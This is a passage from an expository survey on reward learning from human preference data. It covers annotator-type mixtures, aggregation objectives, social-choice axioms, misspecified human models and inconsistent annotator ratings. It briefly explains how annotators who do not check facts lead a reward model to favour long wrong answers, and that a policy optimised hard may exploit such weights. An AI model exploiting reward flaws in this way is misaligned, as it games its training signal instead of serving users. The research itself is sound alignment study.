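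Li and colleagues set the number of types to the true value, then vary it on PERSONA. Accuracy is 65.2% with 4 types, 69.6% with 8, 76.4% with 12 and 76.7% with 16. It levels off at the true number of types, which is encouraging, but this might also happen because 1,905 training comparisons are too few to fit more types.

The problem is deeper if there is no right number of types. Suppose people's probabilities of choosing A are spread evenly between 0 and 1, with no clusters, and everyone answers several questions of the same kind. A mixture of a few types can still reproduce the results exactly.

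| Answers per person | Types that give exactly the same results (shares in brackets) |
|---|---|
| 3 | choose A 79% (50%) or 21% (50%) of the time |
| 5 | choose A 89% (28%), 50% (44%) or 11% (28%) of the time |
| 7 | choose A 93% (17%), 67% (33%), 33% (33%) or 7% (17%) of the time |

With three answers each from enough people, a mixture of two types would have a much higher likelihood than a single type, and adding a third type would not raise it further. The two-type mixture would also predict well. For example, if someone has chosen A twice, the mixture gives a 75% chance of A on the third question, which is exactly right. Yet half of the population chooses A between 25% and 75% of the time, which places them between the two types. If the developer collects more answers from each person, the apparent number of types goes up.

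### What else a type can absorb

According to *What do Reward Models Memorize?* (2026), people in both PRISM and Community Alignment write their own prompts and then judge the responses. This makes it easy to mistake differences between topics for differences between people. For example, if everyone chooses short answers 90% of the time on weather questions and 10% of the time on history questions, but each annotator asks about only one of the two, a reward model that uses only length will find two groups with opposite tastes. Knowing which choices came from the same person doesn't help, because those choices are all about the same topic.

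In PRISM, the first-turn responses come from different language models, but the model that wins then writes all the responses in later turns. People who make different first choices therefore judge different kinds of text from then on, and a mixture could pick up the style of the winning model.

Types can also reflect how carefully people annotate rather than what they prefer. If half the annotators choose the better response 90% of the time and the other half only 60%, a mixture can find two real groups of people. But their rewards put the responses in the same order, so a developer who trained a chatbot for each group would be training both toward the same answers. Differences in how people use a rating scale are similar, and *PEBS* (2026) handles them by adding a correction for each rater to a single reward model, without assuming any types.

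A mixture may also predict better just because it has more parameters. The single reward model in *PEBS* has 7 billion parameters and predicts 64% of choices by people it wasn't trained on, about 3 points more than a version with 0.5 billion. Many mixtures improve on a single model by less than that. A fair comparison would give the single model as many trainable parameters as the whole mixture.

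### Checks that could tell

A simple check is to split each person's answers in half, assign the person to a type separately from each half, and see whether the two assignments agree. The next table shows how often they agree for people who answer six questions, when the majority of the three answers in each half determines whether the person is a "short" or a "long" type. In the last column, the questions in the second half come from a topic that the person doesn't normally ask about.

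| Population | Same type, familiar topics | Same type, new topic |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone flips a coin | 50% | 50% |
| Two camps, choosing short answers 79% and 21% of the time | 80% | 80% |
| Tastes spread evenly, no camps | 74% | 74% |
| Everyone alike, but half ask about weather and half about history | 95% | 5% |

Stability on familiar topics rules out pure chance, but it is highest in a population where everyone has the same tastes. The results on the new topic reveal this uniformity. Neither column clearly distinguishes two camps from a continuous spread, so a developer who wants to know whether the types are distinct needs enough answers from each person to see whether individual tastes form separate clusters.

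The same check works for runs with different random starts and different samples of annotators. Agreement between runs should be well above the level that random assignments reach once their labels are matched. That level may be higher than expected, as it was in the PERSONA test.

The last column requires data from the same people on several topics. Community Alignment, introduced in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), has a median of 26 conversations per annotator, compared with 6 in PRISM. A conversation usually covers one topic, so the developer should hold out whole conversations. Eldagla and colleagues held out separate turns. This is an easier test because other turns from the same conversation may be in the training data, but the individual parts still didn't help.

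Simulations show what a fitting procedure reports when the truth is known. They should use the real dataset's prompts and number of answers per person, and include some populations with no types and some with several. If the procedure finds four types among simulated people who are all alike, finding four among real annotators is weak evidence that those types exist. Planting known differences, as Eldagla and colleagues did, tests whether the procedure misses types that do exist.

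Data not used in the fit can provide further evidence. Before their conversations, PRISM's participants rated how important eight qualities of a response, such as being factual, were to them on scales from 0 to 100. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) uses these ratings to study how people's stated priorities relate to the responses they reward. A developer could fit types to the choices and check whether people assigned to different types also stated different priorities. If they didn't, the types might still be real, since people may not choose according to the priorities they state.

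Community Alignment also has 2,582 prompts that at least ten people answered. If the same ten people had answered several of these prompts, a developer could randomly shuffle their choices among them on each prompt and refit the mixture. This keeps each prompt's vote totals but removes any consistency in how a person answers across prompts. If the mixture predicts new choices just as well after the shuffle, its advantage doesn't come from lasting differences between people.

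## If the types were known, which objective should be optimised?

Suppose a mixture passes all these checks, and the developer knows exactly what each type of annotator wants and how common that type is. The developer still has to decide what the language model should do when the types want different things.

### Four objectives, three answers

Take a question with three possible answers and two types of user. For now, assume that both types' rewards are on the same scale. A type's regret is how much less reward it gets than it would from its favourite answer.

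| Answer | Type 1 (70%) | Type 2 (30%) | Average reward | Reward of the worse-off type | Larger regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long | 10 | 0 | 7.0 | 0 | 4 |
| Medium | 8 | 2 | 6.2 | 2 | 2 |
| Short | 4 | 4 | 4.0 | 4 | 6 |

A developer who maximises average reward gives everyone the long answer. One who protects the worst-off type gives everyone the short answer, and one who minimises the largest regret gives everyone the medium answer. With a separate policy for each type, type 1 gets long answers and type 2 gets short ones.

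The case for maximising average reward is that it counts everyone equally and gives strong preferences more weight than weak ones. Someone who knew the table but not their own type would expect to do best with long answers. But long answers give type 2 nothing, and which answer has the highest average depends on the share of each type. If only 40% of users were type 1, it would be the medium answer. The shares used should be those among users, which may differ from those among annotators.

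Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, choose the policy that maximises the reward of the worst-off type, minus the usual penalty for straying from the reference model. Their algorithm repeatedly finds the type with the lowest reward under the current policy and takes a training step to raise it. They base this on the egalitarian rule in social choice theory, the study of collective decisions. The rule is appealing because people who are already well served can't gain at the expense of the worst served. It also ignores the types' shares, so a minority doesn't lose out when few of its members are hired as annotators. But a type with one member in a thousand counts as much as all the others together, and if EM has fitted a type that doesn't exist, that type could determine the policy.

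Chakraborty and colleagues also prove what they call an impossibility result for RLHF with a single reward. The policy it produces falls short of the best policy for a given type by an amount at least proportional to ε(1 − w), where w is the type's share and ε measures how distinctive its choices are. (The proof sketch squares the gap in rewards, so the formula seems to be missing a square, but small and distinctive types would still have the largest bound.) However, when types want different things, any single policy falls short of the best one for at least one type, including the max–min policy in the table, which gives type 1 a reward of 4 instead of 10. The theorem is therefore a better argument for separate policies than for max–min.

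Their experiments show the harm to minorities more directly. With annotators simulated by GPT-4, a single reward model predicted 70% of one group's choices when the two groups were equally large, but 42% when that group was outnumbered ten to one. In another test, 80% of simulated annotators wanted positive film reviews and 20% wanted short ones. Optimising the single reward produced positive but long reviews, while max–min produced reviews that were both positive and short. But each group hardly cared about what the other wanted, so a short positive review would also maximise average reward and minimise regret. The test therefore shows a problem with fitting a single reward, but not that max–min is the right replacement.

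### Regret and separate policies

Minimising the largest regret avoids one problem with max–min. If a type gives every possible answer a low reward, it will always be the worst off, even when the developer can do almost nothing for it. Regret counts only what a different policy could have given that type. Chidambaram and colleagues define it for type k as

Rₖ(π) = E[rₖ under πₖ] − E[rₖ under π],

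where πₖ is the policy fitted to that type alone. They look for the single policy whose largest regret is smallest, with a penalty for straying from the reference model. Since πₖ is also held close to the reference model, another policy may give the type more reward, and they count such negative regrets as zero.

Computing this exactly requires generating new text throughout training and keeping all the fitted policies in memory, so Chidambaram and colleagues use a less demanding approximation. They train one policy with DPO on everybody's comparisons, measure each type's regret, give more weight to the types with high regret, and repeat. Each round fits one policy to a reweighted population, so it tends to follow that population's Borda count instead of its average reward. In the table's example, this can still lead to the medium answer, which ranks first if annotators compare every pair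 equally often and type 1 has between 44% and 53% of the weight.

Regret also has a weakness, because it depends on answers that nobody will receive. Suppose the model could also answer with a joke, which type 1 gives a reward of −10 and type 2 a reward of 10. Type 2's regret is now 8 for the medium answer and 6 for the short one, so a developer minimising regret should switch from medium to short. The joke scores badly on all three criteria for a single policy, and adding it changes neither the answer with the highest average nor the max–min answer. Measuring regret against a policy that stays near the reference model reduces this problem, because answers that the reference model almost never gives then have less effect.

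Separate policies avoid the compromise if the system knows each user's type. In the table, they then give an average reward of 8.2 and no regret. If the system assigns a share e of each type to the wrong policy, the average falls to 8.2 − 5.4e. Once more than 22% of users get the wrong policy, giving everyone the long answer yields a higher average reward. Chidambaram and colleagues offer their single fair policy for cases where the system doesn't know a user's type. Separate policies also help little when many people must read the same text, or when what one user wants would harm others.

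### Which type is worst off?

The rewards so far have been on a common scale, but comparisons don't provide one. Adding a constant to all of a type's rewards doesn't change its choices. If the developer adds 10 to type 2's rewards in the first table, they become 10, 12 and 14. Type 1 is then never better off than type 2, so max–min switches from the short answer to the long one. The answers with the highest average and the smallest regret stay the same, because the constant cancels when comparing answers.

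A max–min developer therefore needs a way to fix each type's zero point, and Chakraborty and colleagues' algorithm doesn't include one. One option is to measure each type's reward relative to what it gets from the reference model. Another is to rescale each type's rewards so that its worst answer gets 0 and its best gets 1. Regret is then 1 minus reward, so max–min and smallest regret become the same objective. But rescaling assumes that every type has the same amount at stake, which may be false if one type's preferences concern tone and another's concern safety.

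### Whose preference is stronger?

A multiplier on a person's rewards is harder to deal with than an added constant. In the Bradley–Terry model, the probability of choosing A over B depends on A's reward minus B's, divided by the noise, meaning how much the person's judgement varies. The fit sets everyone's noise to 1, so it returns this ratio instead of the difference in reward.

| Type | Real lead of its favourite | Noise | Fitted lead | Chooses its favourite |
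|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type 1, favours A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 73% |
| Type 2, favours B | 0.8 | 0.4 | 2 | 88% |

A's true average lead over B is (1 − 0.8)/2 = 0.1, so A has the higher average reward. Its fitted average lead is (1 − 2)/2 = −0.5, which puts B ahead. The order of the regrets also reverses. Giving everybody A means a true loss of 0.8 for type 2, and giving everybody B means a true loss of 1 for type 1, but the fitted losses are 2 and 1.

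Linked answers don't help, because type 2 would make the same choices if its real lead were 2 and its noise were 1. Even data that identify both fitted rewards perfectly may not determine which response has the higher average.

Averaging the fitted rewards can give careful annotators more influence than careless ones with equally strong preferences, because the fitted scale depends partly on how consistently each person chooses. One could defend that scale by arguing that people choose more consistently when they care more. This is often plausible for one person facing two different questions, but differences in consistency between people can also come from haste, tiredness or unclear instructions.

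Ratings might seem to provide the missing scale, but people use rating scales differently. *PEBS* models a rater's score as

score = slope × reward + offset + noise,

where the reward comes from one shared model, and each rater has their own slope and offset. To avoid overfitting, the method pulls each rater's estimates towards the average, more strongly when there is less data. For 1,394 people in PRISM, who scored responses from 0 to 100, this reduced the typical prediction error from 25.5 points to 23.3. But the share of pairs it ordered correctly stayed at 68.3%, because changing the slope or offset doesn't affect a rater's order (as long as the slope is positive).

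The correction therefore affects the levels and strengths of preferences, which the developer needs to compare types. But it doesn't show why slopes differ. A rater with a steep slope may care a lot or just like using the ends of the scale. A developer who removes the differences assumes that everyone cares equally, while one who keeps them assumes that everyone uses the scale in the same way. Correcting for this by group is hard too, because of six characteristics, including age, education and political orientation, only gender was reliably related to the offsets, and it explained just 1.8% of their variation.

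### What social choice theory adds

If the strengths of different people's preferences can't be compared, it makes sense to look for rules that use only the order in which people rank responses. Social choice theorists judge such rules by axioms, conditions that a reasonable rule should satisfy. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (An and Du, 2026) treats the loss functions used in machine learning as implicit aggregation rules, which can be judged by the same axioms.

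Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, consider two axioms:

- Pareto optimality: if everyone prefers A to B, A must get the higher reward.
- Pairwise majority consistency: if the majority's choices on all pairs form a ranking that the reward model can represent, the rewards must follow that ranking.

They prove that if the reward is a weighted sum of fixed features, maximum likelihood under the Bradley–Terry model violates both axioms for some populations. The same is true of a wide class of convex loss functions. A later paper found an easily corrected mistake in one of the proof's examples.

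A fitted reward model can go against a unanimous preference, as a small example shows. The only features are length and clarity. Type 1 gives them weights of 1 and 0.3, and type 2 gives them weights of −1 and 0.5, so everybody likes clarity. Annotators always choose the response they prefer, and they compare all six pairs equally often.

| Response | Length | Clarity | Type 1 (70%) | Type 2 (30%) | Fitted reward |
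|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0 | 2 | −2 | 1.03 |
| B | 1.5 | 1 | 1.8 | −1 | 0.69 |
| C | 0 | 0.1 | 0.03 | 0.05 | −0.01 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

C is clearer than D and everyone prefers it, but the fitted reward is higher for D because the fitted weight on clarity is −0.08. A beats B by 70% to 30%, and B beats C and D by the same margin, so the model fits the votes better if B's reward is closer to the middle than its length alone would put it. Only a negative weight on clarity can lower B's reward in this way. That weight ranks C and D in the wrong order, but they are so similar that the mistake hardly affects the likelihood.

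*Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026) explains such cases with the idea of a budget. When people disagree, large weights lower the likelihood because they make somebody's votes very improbable. The fit therefore puts its limited weight mostly on common comparisons and on pairs that differ a lot. More flexible models don't necessarily solve the problem. Hollender and Kraiczy prove that Pareto optimality can still fail for polynomial rewards of any fixed degree and for some small neural networks. It holds for linear rewards if the differences between compared responses point in every direction equally often and have the same size, but pairwise majority consistency can fail even then.

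The violation comes from fitting one restricted reward to pooled votes. A developer who knew the types could average their weights instead, which in this example gives 0.4 for length and 0.36 for clarity. Rescaling either type's reward wouldn't make clarity's weight negative, so any weighted average respects unanimous preferences, even if the developer can't compare how strong the two types' preferences are. Average reward can still violate pairwise majority consistency by design, because a strong minority preference can outweigh a weak majority one. Majority consistency is most attractive when nobody can tell how strong the preferences are.

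### How much do the violations matter?

Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, ask why RLHF works well in practice if it violates such basic axioms. They point out that only one person usually labels each comparison, so each pair has a single recorded winner. They prove that reward modelling then satisfies pairwise majority consistency. It also satisfies Condorcet consistency, which requires any response that beats every other to get the highest reward. Where several people label a pair, they suggest replacing the votes with the majority's choice. The fitted rewards then follow the Copeland rule, which ranks responses by how many others they beat.

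This reply is persuasive for a developer who trusts majorities but not measurements of strength of preference. A simple change to the labels gives a rule with well-understood properties, and many datasets already have the required form. But with one label per pair, the "majority" is a single annotator's choice. Suppose 60% of the population prefers one response to each of nine others. If a different person judges each pair, the chance that this response wins all nine comparisons is 0.6⁹, or about 1%. The fit would be consistent with the recorded votes but often not with the population's preferences. Many datasets also have only two responses per prompt, and for these Condorcet consistency only requires ranking the winner above the loser.

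Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy (2026) point out in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* that Xiao and colleagues also assume the reward can take any value for each response. With linear rewards, majority labels restore pairwise majority consistency but not Pareto optimality. Ge and colleagues prove that no rule using only the majority's choices can guarantee Pareto optimality in that case.

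Ge and colleagues propose a rule that satisfies both axioms. It gives first place to the response with the highest Copeland score among those that some linear reward can put first without violating a unanimous preference, then fills each later place in the same way. The rule assumes that a linear reward can represent each person's ranking. Nasipuri and colleagues drop that assumption by adding a correction to each response's reward and minimising the total correction. Because the corrections don't carry over to new responses, Nasipuri and colleagues also propose a version that reduces the mistakes the linear part makes on its own. On a dataset of real preferences, this version had 16% fewer violations than an ordinary Bradley–Terry fit.

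Hollender and Kraiczy argue that the Pareto axiom matters more when the voters are a few principles, such as helpfulness and honesty, than when they are thousands of annotators, who are rarely unanimous. The same applies to a handful of types. If every type prefers one response, it is hard to justify giving the other a higher reward.

### What the annotators were asked to do

Ge and colleagues note that maximum likelihood suits voters who make noisy estimates of a common truth, but doubt that it suits people with different values. The right way to combine the preferences of different types therefore depends on why the developer asked for them. Coyne works out which way is right for each of the three roles described earlier.

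If annotators extend the designers' judgement, disagreement is noise, and a majority label is usually enough. The designers may overrule any annotator, and Coyne sees little reason to give a minority extra weight. If the types were known, the developer would use the type whose judgements match the designers'. Protecting the worst-off type would make no sense, because the objective isn't the annotators' own welfare.

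The same is true if annotators supply evidence about facts. Coyne allows majority labels in this case because, if people judge independently and are each right more often than not, a majority is more reliable than one person. For example, if five such people are each right 70% of the time, their majority is right 84% of the time.

If annotators supply evidence about what the community wants, their disagreement is part of that evidence. Coyne therefore rejects majority labels for this purpose and recommends keeping the percentages. A mixture model can also record which preferences occur together. However, a correct description of what people want doesn't determine how to balance their wishes, so the developer still has to choose between the objectives in the first table.

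Annotators have the authority to help choose the objective only if they are a random or representative sample of the population and the developer agrees to be bound by their judgements. Majority rule is then a natural starting point, especially if people vote on many issues, because those who lose on one may win on another. That reasoning doesn't apply to a type that loses every time, which is a good argument for max–min or for giving such a group more weight. One of Coyne's examples of the authority model is jury learning, in which practitioners decide which groups should determine a system's judgements, and in what proportions. This makes explicit the weights that a single reward fit leaves implicit in the mix of annotators and comparisons.

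A developer who removes annotators for disagreeing with the company can't claim that the remaining ones represent the public. Max–min over the remaining types would protect only people whose views the company had accepted.

Coyne recommends splitting annotation into separate dimensions and deciding how to treat each one. A developer could treat factual accuracy as a matter of evidence and combine everybody's judgements about it. Answer length could vary by user, with medium-length answers for people whose type is unknown. Answering dangerous requests affects people other than the user, so it needs one rule for everyone, which a representative group could decide.

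## Does a fitted reward mean what the designer takes it to mean?

A designer who uses average reward, max–min or regret assumes that if a type's fitted reward is higher for one response than for another, people of that type value the first more. But nobody observes rewards directly, and the likelihood uses r only to predict choices. It would be the same if the designer called r "habit" or "first impression". The fitted reward may therefore measure something other than what the annotator values, even with a single annotator and perfect predictions.

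### Hidden variables in a false model

Statisticians call such a quantity a latent variable, meaning it appears in the model but not in the data. Steinhardt's *Latent Variables and Model Mis-Specification* uses an example about drinks to explain why good predictions don't guarantee that a latent variable has the right values.

Suppose a shop infers how much customers value each drink from what they buy. People want cold drinks on warm days, but the shop doesn't record the temperature. Say a customer chooses a cold drink over a hot one on 90% of warm days and 20% of cool days, and half of the days are warm. The customer then chooses the cold drink 55% of the time overall, so its fitted lead is 0.2, which is close to indifference, although the real leads are 2.2 on warm days and −1.4 on cool ones. If the data include something that goes with warm weather, such as whether the customer also bought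 sunscreen, the model may treat it as a sign of what the customer likes. That improves the predictions, but giving customers sunscreen on a cool day wouldn't make them want a cold drink.

Steinhardt and Evans (2017), in *Model Mis-specification and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, apply this to methods that infer a person's reward from their actions. They imagine someone who does boring work for 99 days to reach an important goal on day 100. A model in which the person enjoys boring work predicts 99 of the 100 days correctly. A model with the right goal could predict all 100, but only if it also gets the details of the plan right. If it gets two days wrong, it scores 98%, and a developer who picks the more accurate model will conclude that the person enjoys boring work. The chosen model would also predict that the person will keep doing that work even if a shortcut to the goal appears.

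Steinhardt and Evans find it reasonable to object that the right model would fit best given fine-grained enough data, because the real goal would show in details such as how the person goes about the work. But they point to a case where a similar hope failed. Language models that treated text as a plain sequence of words predicted it better than models built on trees, even though sentences have a tree structure according to linguistic theory.

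In another example from the same paper, Alice has nine days to finish a tedious task and waits until the last day. After six days, a model that assumes she is rational apart from random errors assigns a high probability to her not caring about the task. Once she finishes it, the model attributes everything she did to random error, and its estimate of the task's value to her returns to roughly where it started. A model that allows for people giving too much weight to immediate unpleasantness never assigns a high probability to her not caring.

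### When annotators don't check

The same thing can happen in a dataset of comparisons. Suppose that annotators comparing answers to factual questions care only about correctness. Each pair has one correct and one wrong answer, and one of the two is longer. Checking the facts takes effort, so annotators don't always do it. When they check, they choose the correct answer 90% of the time. When they don't, they choose the longer answer 90% of the time, because longer answers look better researched.

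The developer fits a reward with two weights, a for being correct and b for being the longer answer. The longer answer then wins with probability σ(b + a) if it is correct and σ(b − a) if it is wrong. With unlimited data, the fit depends on how often people check:

| Annotators check | Longer answer wins if correct | Longer answer wins if wrong | Weight on correctness | Weight on length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
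| always | 90% | 10% | 2.20 | 0 |
| 95% of the time | 90% | 14% | 2.01 | 0.19 |
| 70% of the time | 90% | 34% | 1.43 | 0.77 |
| 40% of the time | 90% | 58% | 0.94 | 1.26 |

The annotators want the same thing in every row, but in the last row a long wrong answer gets a higher reward than a short correct one. The fitted model matches every choice probability exactly, so neither more data nor a test on new comparisons of the same kind would reveal a problem.

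Improving the fit can make the reward worse. Suppose the developer first fits a reward with correctness as its only feature. In the last row, if both kinds of pair are equally common, this reward predicts 66% of choices and ranks every correct answer above every wrong one. Adding length raises the accuracy to 74% and the average log-likelihood from −0.64 to −0.50, but the reward now ranks the long wrong answer above the short correct one. A developer who selects reward models by how well they predict held-out choices would pick the reward that includes length.

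### Preferences and mistakes

People who really liked long answers could have made the same choices. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that this ambiguity arises for any behaviour. They describe a person by a reward and a planner, which is a rule that turns the reward into behaviour, mistakes included. For any behaviour and any reward, some planner produces that behaviour from that reward. The proof takes one line, because one such planner produces the behaviour whatever the reward is.

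More data doesn't help, since the theorem already assumes that the observer knows what the person would do in every situation. The ambiguity is also far more serious than an unknown constant or scale. Armstrong and Mindermann combine their theorem with an earlier result to show that, for any policy a system follows, some reward consistent with the person's behaviour gives that policy at least half the maximum possible regret.

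An obvious response is to prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that produces the planner and the reward. Together these two determine the behaviour, so the program can't be much shorter than the shortest one for the behaviour alone. Three absurd explanations come close to that limit, because each adds only a few lines to a description of what the person does:

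- The person wants nothing and acts from fixed habit.
- The person wants to do exactly what they do, and always succeeds.
- The person wants the opposite of everything they do, and always fails.

Reversing the sign of both the reward and the planner takes only a few lines of code. So any sensible explanation of a person's behaviour has an alternative of about the same length in which the person wants the opposite.

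The sensible explanation is probably longer than the absurd ones, because it has to specify which actions are mistakes and how large they are. For example, it has to account for irrelevant numbers influencing how much people will pay, an effect that seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the sensible explanation is longer but do not prove it. The results on simplicity assume a programming language in which operations like reversing a sign are short.

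A Bradley–Terry fit avoids the ambiguity by assuming a fixed planner that makes only random errors. This rules out the possibility that people want the opposite of what they choose, but any systematic error then ends up in the reward, as the preference for length did.

### How much one has to assume about people

Armstrong and Mindermann don't conclude that the task is hopeless. People constantly judge what others want and where they go wrong, and their judgements often agree, so people must share some assumptions beyond simplicity. A few of these might be enough to infer the rest from data.

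In the length example, it would be enough to assume that annotators' choices better reflect what they value when they know which answer is correct. The developer could then reveal the verified answer on a random sample of comparisons. If annotators choose the correct answer 90% of the time whatever its length, the first row of the table applies, and the weight on length came from annotators not checking the answers. If they still choose the longer answer, they probably like length for its own sake.

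Simulations also suggest that it helps to model people's biases correctly when inferring their rewards. *Human irrationality* (2021) compared two ways of inferring rewards from simulated people with various biases. One used the correct model of each person's bias, and the other always assumed that people were rational apart from random noise. Wrongly assuming rationality did far more damage than the biases themselves. For example, a short-sighted person may head for a small reward nearby because they don't look far enough ahead to notice a bigger one. An observer who assumes they have foresight would conclude that the nearby reward must be nearly as good as the bigger one.

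Steinhardt proposes that the fitted values should predict well in many situations, including ones where somebody has changed the conditions. This is a more demanding standard than accuracy on one dataset, and revealing the verified answers is one way to test it. But Steinhardt and Evans describe a case that even this standard can't settle. Bob smokes, and would go on smoking even if a fully effective treatment existed. The theory that he values smoking predicts his behaviour in all of these situations, yet he may be addicted or in denial about the risks. People would decide using what they know about addiction, which is hard to turn into a formal assumption. Steinhardt and Evans mention relying on choices that people make after long thought, expert advice or a trial period, but they consider it an open problem to turn this into a workable algorithm.

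### The cost of small errors

No model of annotators will be exactly right, so it matters how much a small error in the model distorts the reward. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, study this for rewards inferred by maximum likelihood from demonstrations, such as recordings of someone steering a vehicle.

Their first result is discouraging because it holds for any dataset of continuous actions and any limit on the error in the human model, however small. There is always a possible demonstrator who stays within that limit in every situation, but for whom the squared error in the inferred reward is more than half of the largest possible. The proof constructs a demonstrator who behaves like the assumed model except at the exact actions in the dataset, where there are narrow spikes of probability. The spikes are so narrow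 that they hardly affect the KL divergence between real and assumed behaviour, but they determine the likelihood, which depends only on the observed actions.

Hong and colleagues consider such a person unlikely, and their second result rules them out. It assumes that the log-probability of each action, as a function of the reward parameters, curves downwards at a rate of at least c everywhere. In that case,

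expected squared error in the reward parameters ≤ (2 / c) × average KL divergence.

Halving the divergence therefore halves the bound. In experiments on simple grid worlds and the game Lunar Lander, with both simulated biases and data from real people, small errors in the human model didn't lead to large errors in the reward.

In a pairwise comparison, an annotator has only two options, so a narrow spike in the reward can't go undetected. If the reward has several features, the second theorem doesn't apply directly, because one comparison gives information about only one combination of their weights and its log-likelihood is flat in the other directions. The average log-likelihood over varied comparisons does curve in those directions, so with unlimited data the same reasoning gives a similar bound. The curvature is p(1 − p) times the squared difference in features, where p is the predicted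 probability of the choice. The bound is therefore about 25 times looser for pairs where the model gives one option a 99% probability than for pairs where it gives each option 50%.

In the length example, if annotators skip 5% of the checks, the weight on length is 0.19, less than a tenth of the weight on correctness. A weight this small is usually harmless, though a policy trained hard against the reward may still exploit it. If annotators skip 60% of the checks, the assumption that they choose by correctness is badly wrong, and the bound is too loose to be useful.

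### What comparisons leave open if the model is right

Suppose instead that annotators choose exactly as the model assumes. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) work out what unlimited data would still leave undetermined about the reward in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*. In the tasks they study, each step has a reward, and annotators compare sequences of steps by their total reward, with later steps counting for less. Annotators either make logistic errors, as in Bradley–Terry, or make no errors.

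| Data | What remains undetermined | Can this change the best policy for the same task? |
|---|---|---|
| Noisy comparisons of sequences of any length | rewards of impossible steps | no |
| Noisy comparisons of complete runs | rewards of unreachable steps, and shaping | no |
| Error-free comparisons of sequences of any length | rewards of impossible steps, the scale, and in some tasks any distortion that keeps zero and the order of the steps | yes, if outcomes are uncertain |

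Shaping adds γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state) to the reward of each step, where γ is the discount factor and Φ is any function of the state that has the same value in all starting states. Over a complete run, the added terms cancel except for the first, so the total changes by the same amount for every run. Shaping therefore doesn't affect the best policy, but it can mislead a developer who inspects the reward of a single step to find out what the annotators valued. A step may have a high reward only because a later one has a correspondingly low reward.

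The last row of the table can affect what the system does. Suppose a chatbot gets an ambiguous question, and asking the user to clarify is worth 1, guessing right is worth 3 and guessing wrong is worth 0. If half of its guesses are right, guessing is worth 1.5 on average, so the chatbot should guess. Annotators who never make mistakes would reveal only that they prefer a right guess to clarifying and clarifying to a wrong guess. A reward of 1.5 for a right guess would fit their choices equally well, but guessing would then be worth only 0.75 on average, so the chatbot should ask.

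Noisy annotators are more informative here. Under the Bradley–Terry model, they would prefer a right guess to clarifying 88% of the time if the guess has a reward of 3, and 62% of the time if it has a reward of 1.5. But Skalse and colleagues stress that inferring rewards this way relies heavily on the precise form of the noise. If real errors follow a different curve, fitting the model to the same percentages will give the wrong reward gaps.

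The impossible steps in the first column of exceptions can become a problem when the system moves to a new environment. If a developer trains a reward model on conversations and then gives the chatbot access to email, the chatbot can take steps that no annotator could compare. The reward for those steps depends mostly on how the learning algorithm happens to extrapolate.

Demonstrations have a further ambiguity that comparisons of single steps avoid. Suppose an action leads to one of two outcomes equally often. Rewards of 1 and 1 for the outcomes have the same average as rewards of 101 and −99, so a person's choice of action can't distinguish the two pairs. If the first outcome becomes certain in a new environment, the action's expected reward differs by 100 between them. Annotators who compare the outcomes directly would reveal the difference.

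### What annotators' answers reflect

These problems matter more if annotators lack clear preferences or report them unreliably. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that this is often the case. Political scientists and psychologists have found for decades that people answer questions on which they have no opinion, and that some choose A over B in a direct comparison but rate B higher.

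Ghafouri and colleagues searched two datasets, PRISM and PluriHarms, for pairs of very similar items rated by the same person. In PluriHarms, people rate how harmful a request is from 0 to 100. The researchers counted two ratings as inconsistent if they differed by at least 15 points, which was true of 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM (20%) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (36%). They report a rate of 56% for the median annotator in PRISM, which is hard to reconcile with 20% overall unless a few people contributed many consistent pairs or the median leaves out people who were never inconsistent.

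Among the inconsistent pairs in PRISM, 44 involved exactly the same prompt and response, with an average difference of 35 points. One person rated the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Ghafouri and colleagues sorted the 44 cases by their likely cause:

| Likely cause | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| No real preference | 25 | the greeting |
| Preference made up on the spot | 14 | a neutral answer on whether Kanye is a good role model, rated 87 and 54 |
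| Failure of measurement | 4 | a reply that only repeated the prompt, rated 47 and 1 |
| Genuine but unsettled view | 1 | agreement that nobody who leads an insurrection can be a good person, rated 63 and 85 |

These causes are interpretations. Ghafouri and colleagues assign them partly by content, because they reason that a greeting gives people nothing to have a preference about, so it isn't surprising that all the inconsistencies on generic content fall in the first row. The shares describe only the ratings already found to be inconsistent, not PRISM as a whole.

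It is also unclear how much of this applies to comparisons. PRISM's participants rate responses from several models to the same prompt, so the same greeting might get 10 next to a better one and 100 next to a worse one. A Bradley–Terry fit uses only which response was rated higher, and that order can stay the same even when the ratings change.

The PluriHarms figure also needs care, because only three of the seven pairs of prompts meant the same thing. In the other four, one request was supposed to be more harmful. On the three equivalent pairs, 29% of people's ratings differed by more than 15 points and 17% by more than 30. One person gave 100 to a request for steps to override a reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, and 0 to a request for a plan to maximise its power by manipulating boron levels while suppressing automatic shutdown. "Maximise power output" may sound like ordinary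 engineering to someone who doesn't know reactors. If many annotators react to such wording, a reward model will learn to score requests as harmless when they contain harmless-sounding phrases, much as it learned to score longer answers as better.

Random inconsistency is less dangerous. If 20% of answers are coin flips, a response that would win 90% of the time wins 82%, and its fitted lead falls from 2.2 to 1.5, but it still comes first. But the errors in PluriHarms don't look purely random. The more consistent half of the annotators rated harm 13 points higher on average, and removing the highly inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues take this as a sign that inconsistency biases the data towards leniency. Another possible explanation is that an annotator who gives nearly every request 100 will look both strict and consistent.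 Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering annotators produces better reward models.

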